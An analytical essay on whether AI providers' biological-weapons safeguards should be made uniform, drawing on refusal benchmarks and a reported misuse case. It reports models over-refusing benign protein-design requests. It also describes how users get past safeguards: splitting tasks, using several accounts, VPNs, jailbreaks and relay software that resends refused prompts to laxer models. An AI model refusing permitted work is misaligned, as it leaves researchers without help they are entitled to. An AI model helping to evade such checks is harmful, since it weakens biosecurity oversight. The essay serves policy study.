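# The costs of uniform AI biosecurity safeguards

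## What a biological safeguard consists of and what can be made uniform

AI biosecurity safeguards are measures AI companies take to keep their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. They include training models to decline certain questions, filters that block requests or answers, and checks on who the user is. Each provider (a company that gives people access to a model) assembles its own set of safeguards. Some sets are stricter than others, so a person whom one provider refuses can try another. Many people in industry and government therefore want common rules, and some have begun writing them.

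Such rules are hard to write because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, says the information behind a bioweapon is the same information that goes into an antidote or a vaccine. A provider therefore has to decide which parts of virology to restrict rather than put the whole field off limits.

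Common rules also have drawbacks. If every provider relies on the same filter, a flaw in it leaves them all vulnerable. A negotiated standard may be only as strict as the most reluctant party will accept, and competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. How much these drawbacks matter depends on exactly what the providers share.

### One request through a provider's system

Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot why antibodies from her vaccinated mice neutralise one strain of a mosquito-borne virus better than another. The question is routine in vaccine research, but it also concerns how a virus escapes immunity, a subject providers monitor.

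Before the student typed anything, the provider had already settled part of the answer she gets by writing a taxonomy. This is a list of biological topics and tasks sorted by how the system should handle them: answer freely, answer in general terms, answer only for vetted users, or never answer. Independent evaluators write such lists too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents one, with test prompts on dangerous topics and a separate "permit" set for checking that models still answer what they should. Whether the student's question counts as ordinary immunology or as immune evasion depends on the wording of two neighbouring entries in the taxonomy, and every later step relies on that classification.

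The developer may also have removed some texts, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, from the model's training data. Refusal training comes next. Developers show the model sample requests with the answers they want, including refusals, and then reward the answers that human raters prefer. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, explains that refusal training changes how the model behaves but leaves the underlying capability in place. Further training can therefore undo it, and unusual prompts known as jailbreaks can get around it. A refusal can also be partial. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes holding back enough detail to prevent misuse by a novice, so the student might get a sound general explanation without the specifics.

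Classifiers are AI models, separate from the main model, that score the incoming request, the outgoing answer or both, and block whatever scores too high. Some are general language models instructed to look for dangerous content. Developers train others only for this job, as Anthropic did with its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built from written rules on what to permit and restrict. A user can sometimes get past a classifier by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or by spreading the steps over several accounts. At OpenAI, a suspicious request also triggers an automated review, and human reviewers step in when needed.

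The response can also depend on who is asking. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run trusted access programmes, in which they vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. If the student's laboratory has passed such a check, she may get an answer that an anonymous account would not. Providers also block whole countries by location, though users can often get around this with a virtual private network.

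The last part of the safeguard is monitoring an account over time. OpenAI found that successful weaponization would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions, according to *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary of how the company prepared its ChatGPT agent for release. A provider that misses one message can therefore still catch the pattern and suspend the account. This gets harder when the model acts as an agent and operates scientific software by itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents should be monitored differently from chatbots, because the warning signs may be scattered across tool calls, code and data access instead of appearing in a single exchange.

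Several of these parts came into play in a case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a user sought help from the company's model Claude with a grant application for gain-of-function research (work that alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property) on the transmissibility and immune evasion of the chikungunya virus. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological classifier blocked the request in May 2026. The company linked the proposed work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. It also found that an intermediary platform was getting around its regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform sent it to other models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic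 banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator returned under new identities.

The fallback shows that software can find a laxer provider for a user. The case is much weaker as evidence of an averted attack. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, the company said it could not assert that the working scientists in this and four similar cases intended harm.

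### Missed harm and over-refusal

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through (a false negative) or by blocking a legitimate one (an over-refusal). For a given classifier, a provider can usually reduce one type of error only by accepting more of the other.

Say a provider receives 100,000 legitimate biology requests and 100 harmful ones, and its classifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. The provider picks a threshold and blocks every request that scores above it.

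| Block above | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked (of 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 12,000 |

The scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap. The student's honest question about immune escape might score 0.6, and a carefully worded harmful request 0.4, so any threshold low enough to block the harmful request also blocks the student's question. The problem is worse because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones. In the middle row, the provider blocks 3,090 requests, of which 90 are harmful, so about 97% of the requests it blocks have a legitimate purpose. A better classifier would separate the two groups of scores and improve both columns, while moving the threshold only improves one column at the expense of the other. Two providers with equally good classifiers can therefore look very different to users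 because they chose different thresholds.

Measurements show the same tension. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts, written by experts on weapons, terrorism and crime, with a benign version, so that a tester can measure both missed harm and over-refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had a low average risk score of 14.09 out of 100 but the highest over-refusal rate. According to The Free Press Journal's article *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, Anthropic concedes in its September report that a classifier cannot both enable the scientific benefit and prevent the harm when both depend on the same knowledge. Changing the classifier's threshold does not solve this problem, but knowing who the user is might help, which is the reasoning behind trusted access.

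### Five things that "uniform" can mean

Calls for uniform safeguards, and warnings against them, often concern quite different proposals.

Providers could use **the same component**, such as one classifier that a single organisation trains and everybody runs. This would spare small firms a good deal of work, but a jailbreak that beat the classifier at one provider would probably beat it at the rest. As far as public documents show, no large developers share a biology classifier today. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that the specific configuration of safeguards varies between developers, and it found custom-trained classifiers in the safety frameworks of only some of its members. Some sharing happens indirectly, because a small company that builds its product on a large developer's model also gets that developer's safeguards.

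Alternatively, providers could use **the same definition**, with each building its own classifier from a shared taxonomy such as BioTIER's list. Because the classifiers would differ, a phrasing that gets past one might fail on another. But if the list omits a dangerous technique, every provider that follows it will miss that technique, and if it includes a harmless field, researchers in that field will meet the same refusal from all of them.

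**The same minimum level** fixes the result but leaves the method open. A rule might require every provider to block at least 95 of 100 agreed harmful requests. Such a rule is a floor if it lets providers be stricter, and a ceiling if it forbids or discourages going further. The main risk is in the bargaining over the number. A less obvious problem is that a provider can meet this rule by blocking all virology requests, unless the rule also limits over-refusal.

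Developers can all be given **the same test** without having to reach a particular score. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI ran identical attacks under identical conditions against several leading models. It argues that a common test was overdue because laboratories had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. The danger is that developers tune their systems to the test, and that anything the test omits goes unmeasured at every company.

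**A shared reporting format** is the least demanding form of uniformity. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) offers a template, written as a sample safety policy for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, placed the template in the public domain for anyone to adapt. A shared format takes staff time and can make safeguards look more comparable than they are.

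Any of these can exist without the others. Two providers could fill in the same form about unrelated classifiers, or run the same classifier at different thresholds. So even a conclusive argument that a single classifier for everyone would be dangerous is not an argument against a common test. Likewise, a competition lawyer who objects to rivals agreeing on which customers to refuse may accept a template in which each firm describes what it already does.

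### Who writes the common material

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a taxonomy of biological safeguards in a 2025 brief. The taxonomy sorts safeguards by function: limiting what the model knows, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse, controlling access, and supporting defences elsewhere, such as the screening of DNA orders. It gives each technique's biological use and known limitations, and for techniques within the developers' own systems it also marks how widely members have adopted them. Only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appeared in every member's safety framework, and members built and configured these separately. The brief marks identity checks on users as experimental or proposed.

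In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum does not recommend an ideal combination of safeguards based on their effectiveness because, it says, how to measure their resistance to new attacks is still being researched. Its catalogue provides a shared vocabulary, but a regulator could not use it to set a minimum level without first settling the question of effectiveness that the Forum left open. The Forum does favour several layers of imperfect barriers with "uncorrelated failure modes", but this argument concerns the successive barriers facing one attacker and does not directly address whether rival providers should use the same ones.

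The Frontier Model Forum's other publications mostly concern measurement. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* begins by observing that current evaluations differ substantially in methods, purpose and terminology. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) suggests that harmonized practice may help in choosing a baseline for judging a model's added risk. The Forum has since proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the rating gives four scores from zero to three, for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. So far it covers only cyberattacks, and its makers advise against relying on version 1.0 while they collect comments.

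Independent evaluators such as SecureBio, METR and FAR.AI contribute tests and templates. MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, contributes a standardized jailbreak test that compares a model's safety under normal use with its safety under attack, though the test is not specific to biology. A body with more authority may follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' plan in September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, cites unnamed sources for a list of planned functions that includes support for third-party testing before release, rules for reporting incidents and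 accreditation of auditors, but not a common classifier.

Governments have moved toward common duties and tests. In November 2026 Australia announced that it would legislate to require published safety frameworks, independent evaluation and rapid notice of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the thresholds for which companies or models are covered are still missing. The United States finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that, as of September, the government had not published the framework and neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results or who took part.

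## Differences between providers and the case for common rules

The main argument for common rules is that a strict provider can do little on its own. It has three premises:

1. Providers differ in how readily they refuse dangerous biological requests.
2. A user whom one provider refuses can try another at little cost.
3. Someone planning a biological attack needs only one model that is capable enough to help and willing to do so.

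If all three hold, the laxest capable provider sets the level of protection for everybody. Suppose provider A refuses 96 of 100 dangerous requests, and provider B, whose model is just as capable, refuses 6. If A improves to 99, a user willing to switch loses almost nothing, because B still answers 94. If B instead improves to 90, the same user can get at most 14 answers from both. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of switching "safeguard arbitrage" and proposes a shared definition of dangerous biological content as a minimum that each developer could adopt independently.

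Switching is easy, as the automatic fallback in the chikungunya case showed. Researchers can switch just as easily. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reached 19 models from about a dozen companies through only three access services. The other two premises need measurements.

### How far apart the providers are

Weidener and colleagues gave the 19 models the same 141 prompts in May 2026, grouped into 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but name different targets. The benign version names a human protein. The borderline version names a protein from a pathogen that needs a high-containment laboratory or that the World Health Organization treats as a priority. The dual-use version names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. If a model helps with the human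 protein and refuses the toxin, the refusal depends on the target rather than the type of work. Each model received each prompt five times, and a panel of other AI models classified the answers.

Refusal rates, counting both outright refusals and answers that avoided the task, ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Llama was included only as a non-frontier comparison, but DeepSeek R1 refused almost as rarely, at 0.3%.

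A low refusal rate on these prompts is not dangerous in itself. A third of them concern ordinary human proteins, and even the dual-use prompts describe plausible research, since a protein that binds a toxin might serve as an antidote. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts as a control, in which they asked for practical steps toward making something more harmful and gave no medical or defensive reason. They did not publish the texts of these prompts. They argue that any well-aligned model should refuse them at least 95% of the time.

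| Control prompts refused (75 attempts per model) | Models |
|---|---|
| 96–100% | Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| 9–73% | GLM-5, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.4 Mini, Amazon Nova Pro |
| About 1% | Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 |

(NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, at 89%, falls between the top two groups.)

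The bottom row supports the arbitrage argument better than the headline range does, because it shows models answering requests that nobody should want them to answer. In the middle row, GPT-5.4 Mini refused 11% of the control prompts while OpenAI's larger GPT-5.5 refused all of them, and Google's two models show a similar but smaller gap. A refused user may therefore need only to switch to a cheaper model from the same provider. Smaller models usually have less biological knowledge, which may be why developers guard them less, but a rule for providers would still have to specify which of their models it covers.

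Weidener and colleagues compared American and Asian models on the benign prompts and found no significant difference in strictness (p = 0.393, meaning that chance alone would often produce a gap as large). Governments might close a regional gap by agreeing among themselves, but the test was too weak to show whether one exists. It included only six Asian models, and the single European model could not be tested as a group. The American models split into a strict cluster and a very permissive one, and the variation within each region obscured any difference between them. The individual results are more useful here, because Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 both come from China but are at opposite ends of the ranking. The three models in the bottom row of the table come from the United States, France and China, so a rule in any one of those countries would leave a permissive model in each of the other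 two.

The company mattered much more. After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the rest. That estimate is based on four Anthropic models, and the paper's more cautious calculation gives a plausible range of about 6 to 78 times. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% had the same reason code, which referred to safety policy. This suggests a filter in front of the model more than case-by-case judgement by the model.

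Weidener and colleagues also tested five models on 36 of the prompts while varying the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The refusal rates of Anthropic's two models barely changed. Amazon Nova Pro went from refusing none of the prompts to refusing 86.7% of them when the instructions told it to refuse whenever in doubt. A company can therefore make a permissive model strict with a few sentences, but a minimum standard met this way could block much legitimate work. The prompts were divided equally among the three risk levels, so even if Nova Pro refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones.

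BioTIER tests models with more direct questions. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three sets: 249 on narrow topics with catastrophic potential, which a model should refuse for everyone; 149 on dual-use research, which it should answer only for verified researchers; and 144 on harmless biology, which it should always answer. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. Refusal rates on the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts.

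Google and OpenAI both became much stricter without a binding common standard, which is some evidence against the need for common rules. Google's models went from refusing roughly 9–12% of the restricted prompts in the Gemini 2.5 series to 45–54% in the 3.x series, and OpenAI's went from 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to 47–73% in the GPT-5 series.

What companies do voluntarily they can also undo. On 2 July, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models that they had first tested in May:

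| Model | Restricted prompts refused, May 2026 | Restricted prompts refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

Gemini's gain came with a new filter outside the model. None of its refusals came from Google's interface in May, but nearly all of them did in July. All four models answered the harmless prompts almost as often as before. Because safeguards can change this quickly, any ranking of providers soon goes out of date, and a regulator who tested a model only at release might certify a safeguard that the company would change within weeks.

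Both groups of researchers have some stake in the results. Weidener and colleagues all work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write from the standpoint of laboratories that want a model to run their protein-design software without stopping. SecureBio, which produced BioTIER, received some funding from several AI companies and two philanthropic funders, though Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the design or analysis. SecureBio also campaigns for standardized testing and offers BioTIER as an example. Weidener and colleagues have more reason to notice over-refusal and SecureBio has more reason to notice missed harm, yet both groups found a gap of over 90 points.

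### What a refused user gains by switching

Wide differences between models would matter less if a user had to combine answers from dozens of them. Marshall and colleagues checked this by counting how many of the 398 restricted prompts at least one model in a set would answer. They treated a prompt as refused if the model declined it in at least seven of ten runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 prompts (95.2%). Adding a second permissive model raised the total to 384. Six models together answered 388, and all 52 models refused the other ten.

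The premise that one permissive model is enough looks right, at least in terms of which requests models will answer. The stricter models mostly refuse what the laxer ones refuse and a good deal more, so someone who has found the most permissive model has little reason to consult the others.

The same calculation gives a different result for the four closed models in the July test, which together answered around 60% of the restricted prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total, and combining GPT-5.5 with Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro yielded 9.3% more answers than GPT-5.5 alone. Using several of the leading closed models therefore gets a user slightly more answers, but most of the gap is the difference between the strictest model and any of the other three. A common minimum standard could narrow that gap, because all four companies control who uses their models and how.

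RefusalBench compared which prompts the models refuse as well as how many. Weidener and colleagues correlated the models' refusals prompt by prompt and grouped models with similar patterns. One group of seven contained the four Claude models, Kimi K2.6, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini. These models mostly refused more as the target became more dangerous, though their overall refusal rates differed widely. The other eleven frontier models showed little of this pattern, mostly because they seldom refused.

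In Weidener and colleagues' study, DeepSeek R1's refusals correlated negatively with those of all four Claude models (between −0.23 and −0.33). This probably reflects prompts on which R1 failed to produce a usable answer, rather than a difference in safeguards. R1 gave only about two refusals in 705 answers, which is too few to form a pattern. A supplement to the paper gives R1 a much higher refusal rate on the benign prompts, 11.9%, apparently because it also counts empty and off-topic replies. Weidener and colleagues instead interpret the correlation as a sign of two incompatible ways of refusing, in which Anthropic's models refuse design work and R1 refuses requests to write scripts. If so, a user refused by one could turn to the other, but the data are too weak to rely on this interpretation.

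Neither benchmark measures whether a permissive model is also capable. BioTIER records whether a model supplied the substantive information the user asked for, without checking whether it was correct, so a model that confidently gives a wrong protocol counts as fully permissive. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe their scores as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of "uplift", the practical help that a model gives toward doing harm.

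Direct evidence of uplift is limited. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virology with or without help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, though there were hints of one on individual steps. So many participants in both groups failed to complete the work that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Models have since improved. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents an index that combines several biology benchmarks and shows a clear rise over successive generations, even when refusals count against the score, but benchmark scores do not show what a novice could do in a laboratory. The arbitrage argument is therefore strongest as a precaution. If some models give dangerous help now or will soon, one permissive model would undo much of the protection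 provided by safeguards on the others.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about over-refusal

A common minimum would be easier to defend if strict models answered legitimate questions as readily as permissive ones. BioTIER suggests that most models do. RefusalBench suggests that several of the strictest do not. The two tested some of the same models within weeks of each other:

| Model | RefusalBench: benign refused | RefusalBench: dual-use refused | BioTIER: harmless refused | BioTIER: restricted refused |
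|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | about 2% or less | 67.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 2–5% | 80.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | about 2% or less | under 30% |

(The RefusalBench figures are from May 2026. The BioTIER figures are from each model's first run, between April and July.)

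Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group counts as a harmless request. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short, conceptual questions that a student might ask about immunology or epidemiology. RefusalBench's benign prompts are requests for a working plan, including which software to use, how to design the protein and how to check it. Anthropic's models appear to respond to that difference. On human proteins with no known link to any weapon, they refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. A filter that reacts to hands-on design work will therefore look much stricter on RefusalBench than on BioTIER.

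The harmless prompts that Claude models refused on BioTIER also clustered near the boundary with dangerous topics. Marshall and colleagues see this as misjudgement at the margin and not as a general aversion to biology. That may be fair, but the margin is where many virologists work. (BioSecBench-Refusal, a third benchmark, tests AI agents on longer research tasks.)

Kimi K2.6 does not fit this explanation. It refused nearly everything on RefusalBench, including the benign prompts, yet on BioTIER it answered more than 70% of the prompts it should have refused. It may refuse design requests more readily than direct questions about dangerous topics, though that would be a strange way to set up a safeguard. The access route, the settings or a change by the company might also be responsible. Until someone runs both sets of prompts on the same version of the model through the same route, Kimi's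 place in either ranking deserves little weight.

Claude Opus 4.7 would meet a 25% limit on over-refusal if the regulator tested it with BioTIER's harmless prompts, but would far exceed the limit with RefusalBench's. A common rule would therefore have to specify the kind of work it protects as well as the percentage.

Common rules would also have to avoid rewarding refusal for its own sake. Weidener and colleagues rate models by Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, which here is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. Grok 4.20 came first with 0.787 (81.7% minus 3.0%), although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, the strictest model in the test, scored 0.038. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.234, down from 0.667 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused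 every dual-use prompt, so the newer version could not improve there, and it refused more than twice as many benign prompts.

Refusal rates also don't capture answers that fall between refusal and full help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17% of the dual-use prompts but gave hedged, incomplete answers to another 64%. Eight other frontier models behaved similarly to a lesser degree. Some of these answers may withhold the part that matters, and others may give a full method with a warning. Weidener and colleagues have not yet analysed which answers do which.

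The online leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* now includes Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of the benign prompts and still refused all the dual-use ones when tested on 29 May 2026. Its refusal rate on benign prompts was lower than Opus 4.7's but much higher than Opus 4.6's, though the comparison is rough because two of the three judging models had changed. The leaderboard also calculates J differently, using the 15 control prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 by the paper's main method and 0.92 by the leaderboard's, because it reliably recognises blatant requests but seldom refuses ambiguous ones. It would therefore count as one of the better safeguards or one of the weaker, depending on which method a standard adopted.

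### Competition and the incentive to relax

The arbitrage argument concerns users who switch providers to do harm, but legitimate users switch too, which gives providers a reason to relax their safeguards. A provider that refuses a harmless request may lose a customer and bears that loss alone, while everyone benefits from a prevented attack. Weidener and colleagues note that leading developers already compete openly on over-refusal and advertise lower rates with successive generations. They also cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task. Because a single refusal can halt an automated protein-design system, a laboratory choosing among those six would have an obvious reason to pick one of the other three.

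If every provider had to refuse the same requests, none would lose business to less strict competitors by refusing them. This would be true even if providers were no more public-spirited than before.

Developers' safety frameworks, the published policies they use to decide whether a model is safe to release, sometimes explicitly take rivals into account. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses what the company calls a marginal risk framework to assess whether releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, would add to existing risk. The company rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which under its framework means, among other things, that the model does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models".

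Judging a single release by the risk it adds to existing models is reasonable, because withholding a model prevents little if an equally capable one is already free to download. The problem arises when every developer reasons this way. Suppose one company releases a model with weak biological safeguards. The next company could then release a similar model and truthfully report no added risk, and so could the one after that. No release would make things noticeably worse, yet the first would have set the standard for the rest. A common minimum would prevent this by giving developers a fixed point of comparison.

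Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A safety-minded company thus made a commitment that could slow its development depend on what its rivals do. The change is not evidence that Anthropic loosened its biological filters. Claude Opus 4.8, released after the change, refused about 95% of BioTIER's restricted prompts in both May and July.

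It is harder to find evidence that a provider has weakened a biological safeguard because a rival's were lax. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive between May and July. Competition could be the reason, but so could a technical change or an attempt to cut false refusals for reasons unrelated to rivals. BioTIER's scores don't show which explanation is right.

SecureBio also argues that common rules would bring predictability. It recounts that when Anthropic released its model Fable to the public, American officials worried that users could get around the safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio wants independent testing and a single national system of managed access in place before a similar alarm over biology. The episode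 is a good argument for settling procedures in advance, though a government could do that without requiring every company to use the same safeguard.

### Open-weight models

Common rules work for companies that run models on their own servers. Once someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, no provider can screen the requests or the answers. The download may not include classifiers, identity checks or account monitoring, and the user can switch off any that it does include. The model's refusal training remains, but further training can undo it.

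The most permissive models are disproportionately open-weight. In BioTIER's tests up to July 2026, no open-weight model refused more than 47.1% of the restricted prompts, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B. DeepSeek-V3.1, also open-weight, answered 95.2% of them on its own. Newer models have improved on this. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused 64.6% of the restricted prompts and came second among 13 open models. These are the company's own figures, from a somewhat different procedure, and they describe Beam as released, not as someone might modify it for misuse.

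Open-weight models trail closed ones by only around four months, according to SecureBio, which concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" while capable, permissive open models are freely available. The four-month figure comes from an estimate that the research group Epoch AI published in May 2026. It concerns general capability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

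If the four-month estimate is right, common rules among closed providers would mostly delay misuse. Suppose that a new closed model is the first that could give a novice serious help with a dangerous step, and that every closed provider blocks that help perfectly. An open model with the same ability would appear about four months later, and the block would then stop only people who did not know about the open model or could not run it. Governments and DNA suppliers could still use the delay to prepare, and each new generation of closed models would bring another delay. But the rules would continue to hinder legitimate researchers after each delay had ended.

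SecureBio's conclusion is somewhat too strong, because being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. Beam has 501 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold, so many people will use it through a hosting company. Weidener and colleagues also used hosting services to reach open-weight models. A rule could require these hosts to run classifiers and monitor accounts, as closed providers do. It would miss anyone with the money and skill to run the model privately, but it would cover casual users, who most need a model's help.

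A rule can also apply to developers before release, while they still control the model. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing the most dangerous material from training data, since a model is less likely to reveal information it never learned. Reflection AI's work on Beam is still far from this. The pretraining filters it describes in detail target duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and the company leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

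## When one shared safeguard is riskier than several different ones

The simplest way to make all providers equally strict would be to have them run the same safeguard. Security researchers have long objected to such uniformity. They call a population of identical systems a monoculture, after the planting of a single crop variety, and warn that whatever harms one member can harm them all. In 1970, more than 70% of American farmers grew the same variety of high-yield corn, and a blight destroyed over 15% of North America's corn, according to Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*.

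Applied to AI, the argument is that providers should keep their safeguards different, for three reasons. First, every safeguard has undiscovered weaknesses, and all copies of it share them. Second, a safeguard that many providers use attracts more effort from attackers, because a method that defeats it at one provider works at the others. Third, it is worse for every provider to fail at once than for the same number of failures to happen one at a time.

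The claim about simultaneous failure is the weak one, because its truth depends on how the harm comes about. It is usually false when one person is looking for a single dangerous answer.

### From operating systems to hiring software

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made this argument about Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They cited NIMDA and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) that spread fast because nearly every machine they reached had the same flaws. They argued that spare copies of a system protect against random faults but not against an attack that works on every copy, and that only a mixture of different systems limits the damage from such an attack. The report was published by a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's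 dominance, though the association said the report's conclusions were reached independently.

The claim that every safeguard has weaknesses is easy to support, since providers' classifiers demonstrably make mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the claim for a model that can produce any finite text and a rule that forbids some of those texts. If no algorithm can always tell which texts the rule forbids, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. One such rule forbids instructions based on what they would lead an idealized reader to do. But measured errors are better evidence than this proof, because the theorem gives no error rate and perfect enforcement is possible if outputs have a maximum length, as they do in practice.

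The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why popular software suffers more attacks, an effect it called the "monoculture penalty". Attackers prefer widely used targets, and an infection spreads more easily when most of the machines it reaches are vulnerable. Only the first reason fully applies to AI safeguards. A jailbreak doesn't spread from one provider to the next by itself as a worm does, although copying a prompt takes almost no effort and relay software can do it automatically.

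*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) identifies a problem that can arise without an attack or accident. In its model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. If it had ranked the candidates itself, its first choice would often still have been available, and under the paper's assumptions an independent first choice is better on average than a second choice.

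When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own judgement, this loss outweighs the gain in accuracy. The two firms together then hire worse people than if neither had used it. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other one does, so both adopt it. (Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention the more familiar worry that one shared algorithm can shut an applicant out everywhere, much as a shared classifier could leave a researcher with no provider.)

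AI providers don't compete for requests the way firms compete for candidates, so the theorem does not apply to their safeguards. But providers face a similar incentive. A provider choosing a classifier will look at how often it fails and has little reason to check whether it fails when other providers' classifiers do.

### Replies from computer security

Some security researchers came to think that the 2003 argument was too simple. In October 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, held a workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to require almost identical software on its desktop computers. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by the kind of weakness they use:

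- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes by whoever set up the computer.
- Technology attacks exploit errors by whoever wrote the software.
- Trust attacks exploit a network in which machines trust one another, so that an attacker who controls one can easily take over the rest.

A uniform setup prepared by experts removes many configuration mistakes, which workshop participants thought were probably the main source of successful attacks. But it makes technology attacks worse, because every machine has the same programming errors. Diversity makes trust attacks easier, though, because attackers can choose a machine with a weakness they know how to exploit.

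AI safeguards have rough counterparts to all three:

| Weakness | Example in an AI safeguard | Likely effect of sharing the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Poor setup | A provider forgets to filter one of its access routes | Fewer such mistakes, if experts also supply the setup |
| Error in the product | The classifier does not recognise a certain phrasing | The same phrasing works everywhere |
| One way in is enough | A user needs a dangerous answer from only one provider | Fewer different safeguards to try |

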